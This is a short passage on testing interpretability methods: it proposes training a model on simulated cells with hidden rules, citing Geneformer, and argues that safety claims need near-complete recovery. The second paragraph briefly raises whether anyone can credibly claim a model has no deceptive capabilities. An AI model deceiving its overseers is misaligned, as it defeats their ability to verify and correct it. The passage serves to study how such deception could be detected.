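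If researchers fail to extract knowledge from a scientific model, it can be hard to tell whether their methods failed or the model never learned it. Geneformer, for example, may never have learned how genes regulate one another. Researchers could remove this ambiguity by training a model on simulated cells that follow rules hidden from the interpretability teams, and confirming with probes that the model has learned the rules. If the teams still couldn't recover them, their methods would be at fault, and there would be little reason to expect those methods to work better on a larger and less well-understood system.

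Success would also be worth less for safety than for science. A biologist needs only one good lead and can rule out false ones by experiment. Orgad and colleagues ask whether anyone can credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. To support such a claim, a method would have to find nearly everything relevant in the model, and a few discoveries do not show how much it missed. The simulated cells could help estimate how much a method misses, since the organisers would know all the rules and could count the share that each team recovered.
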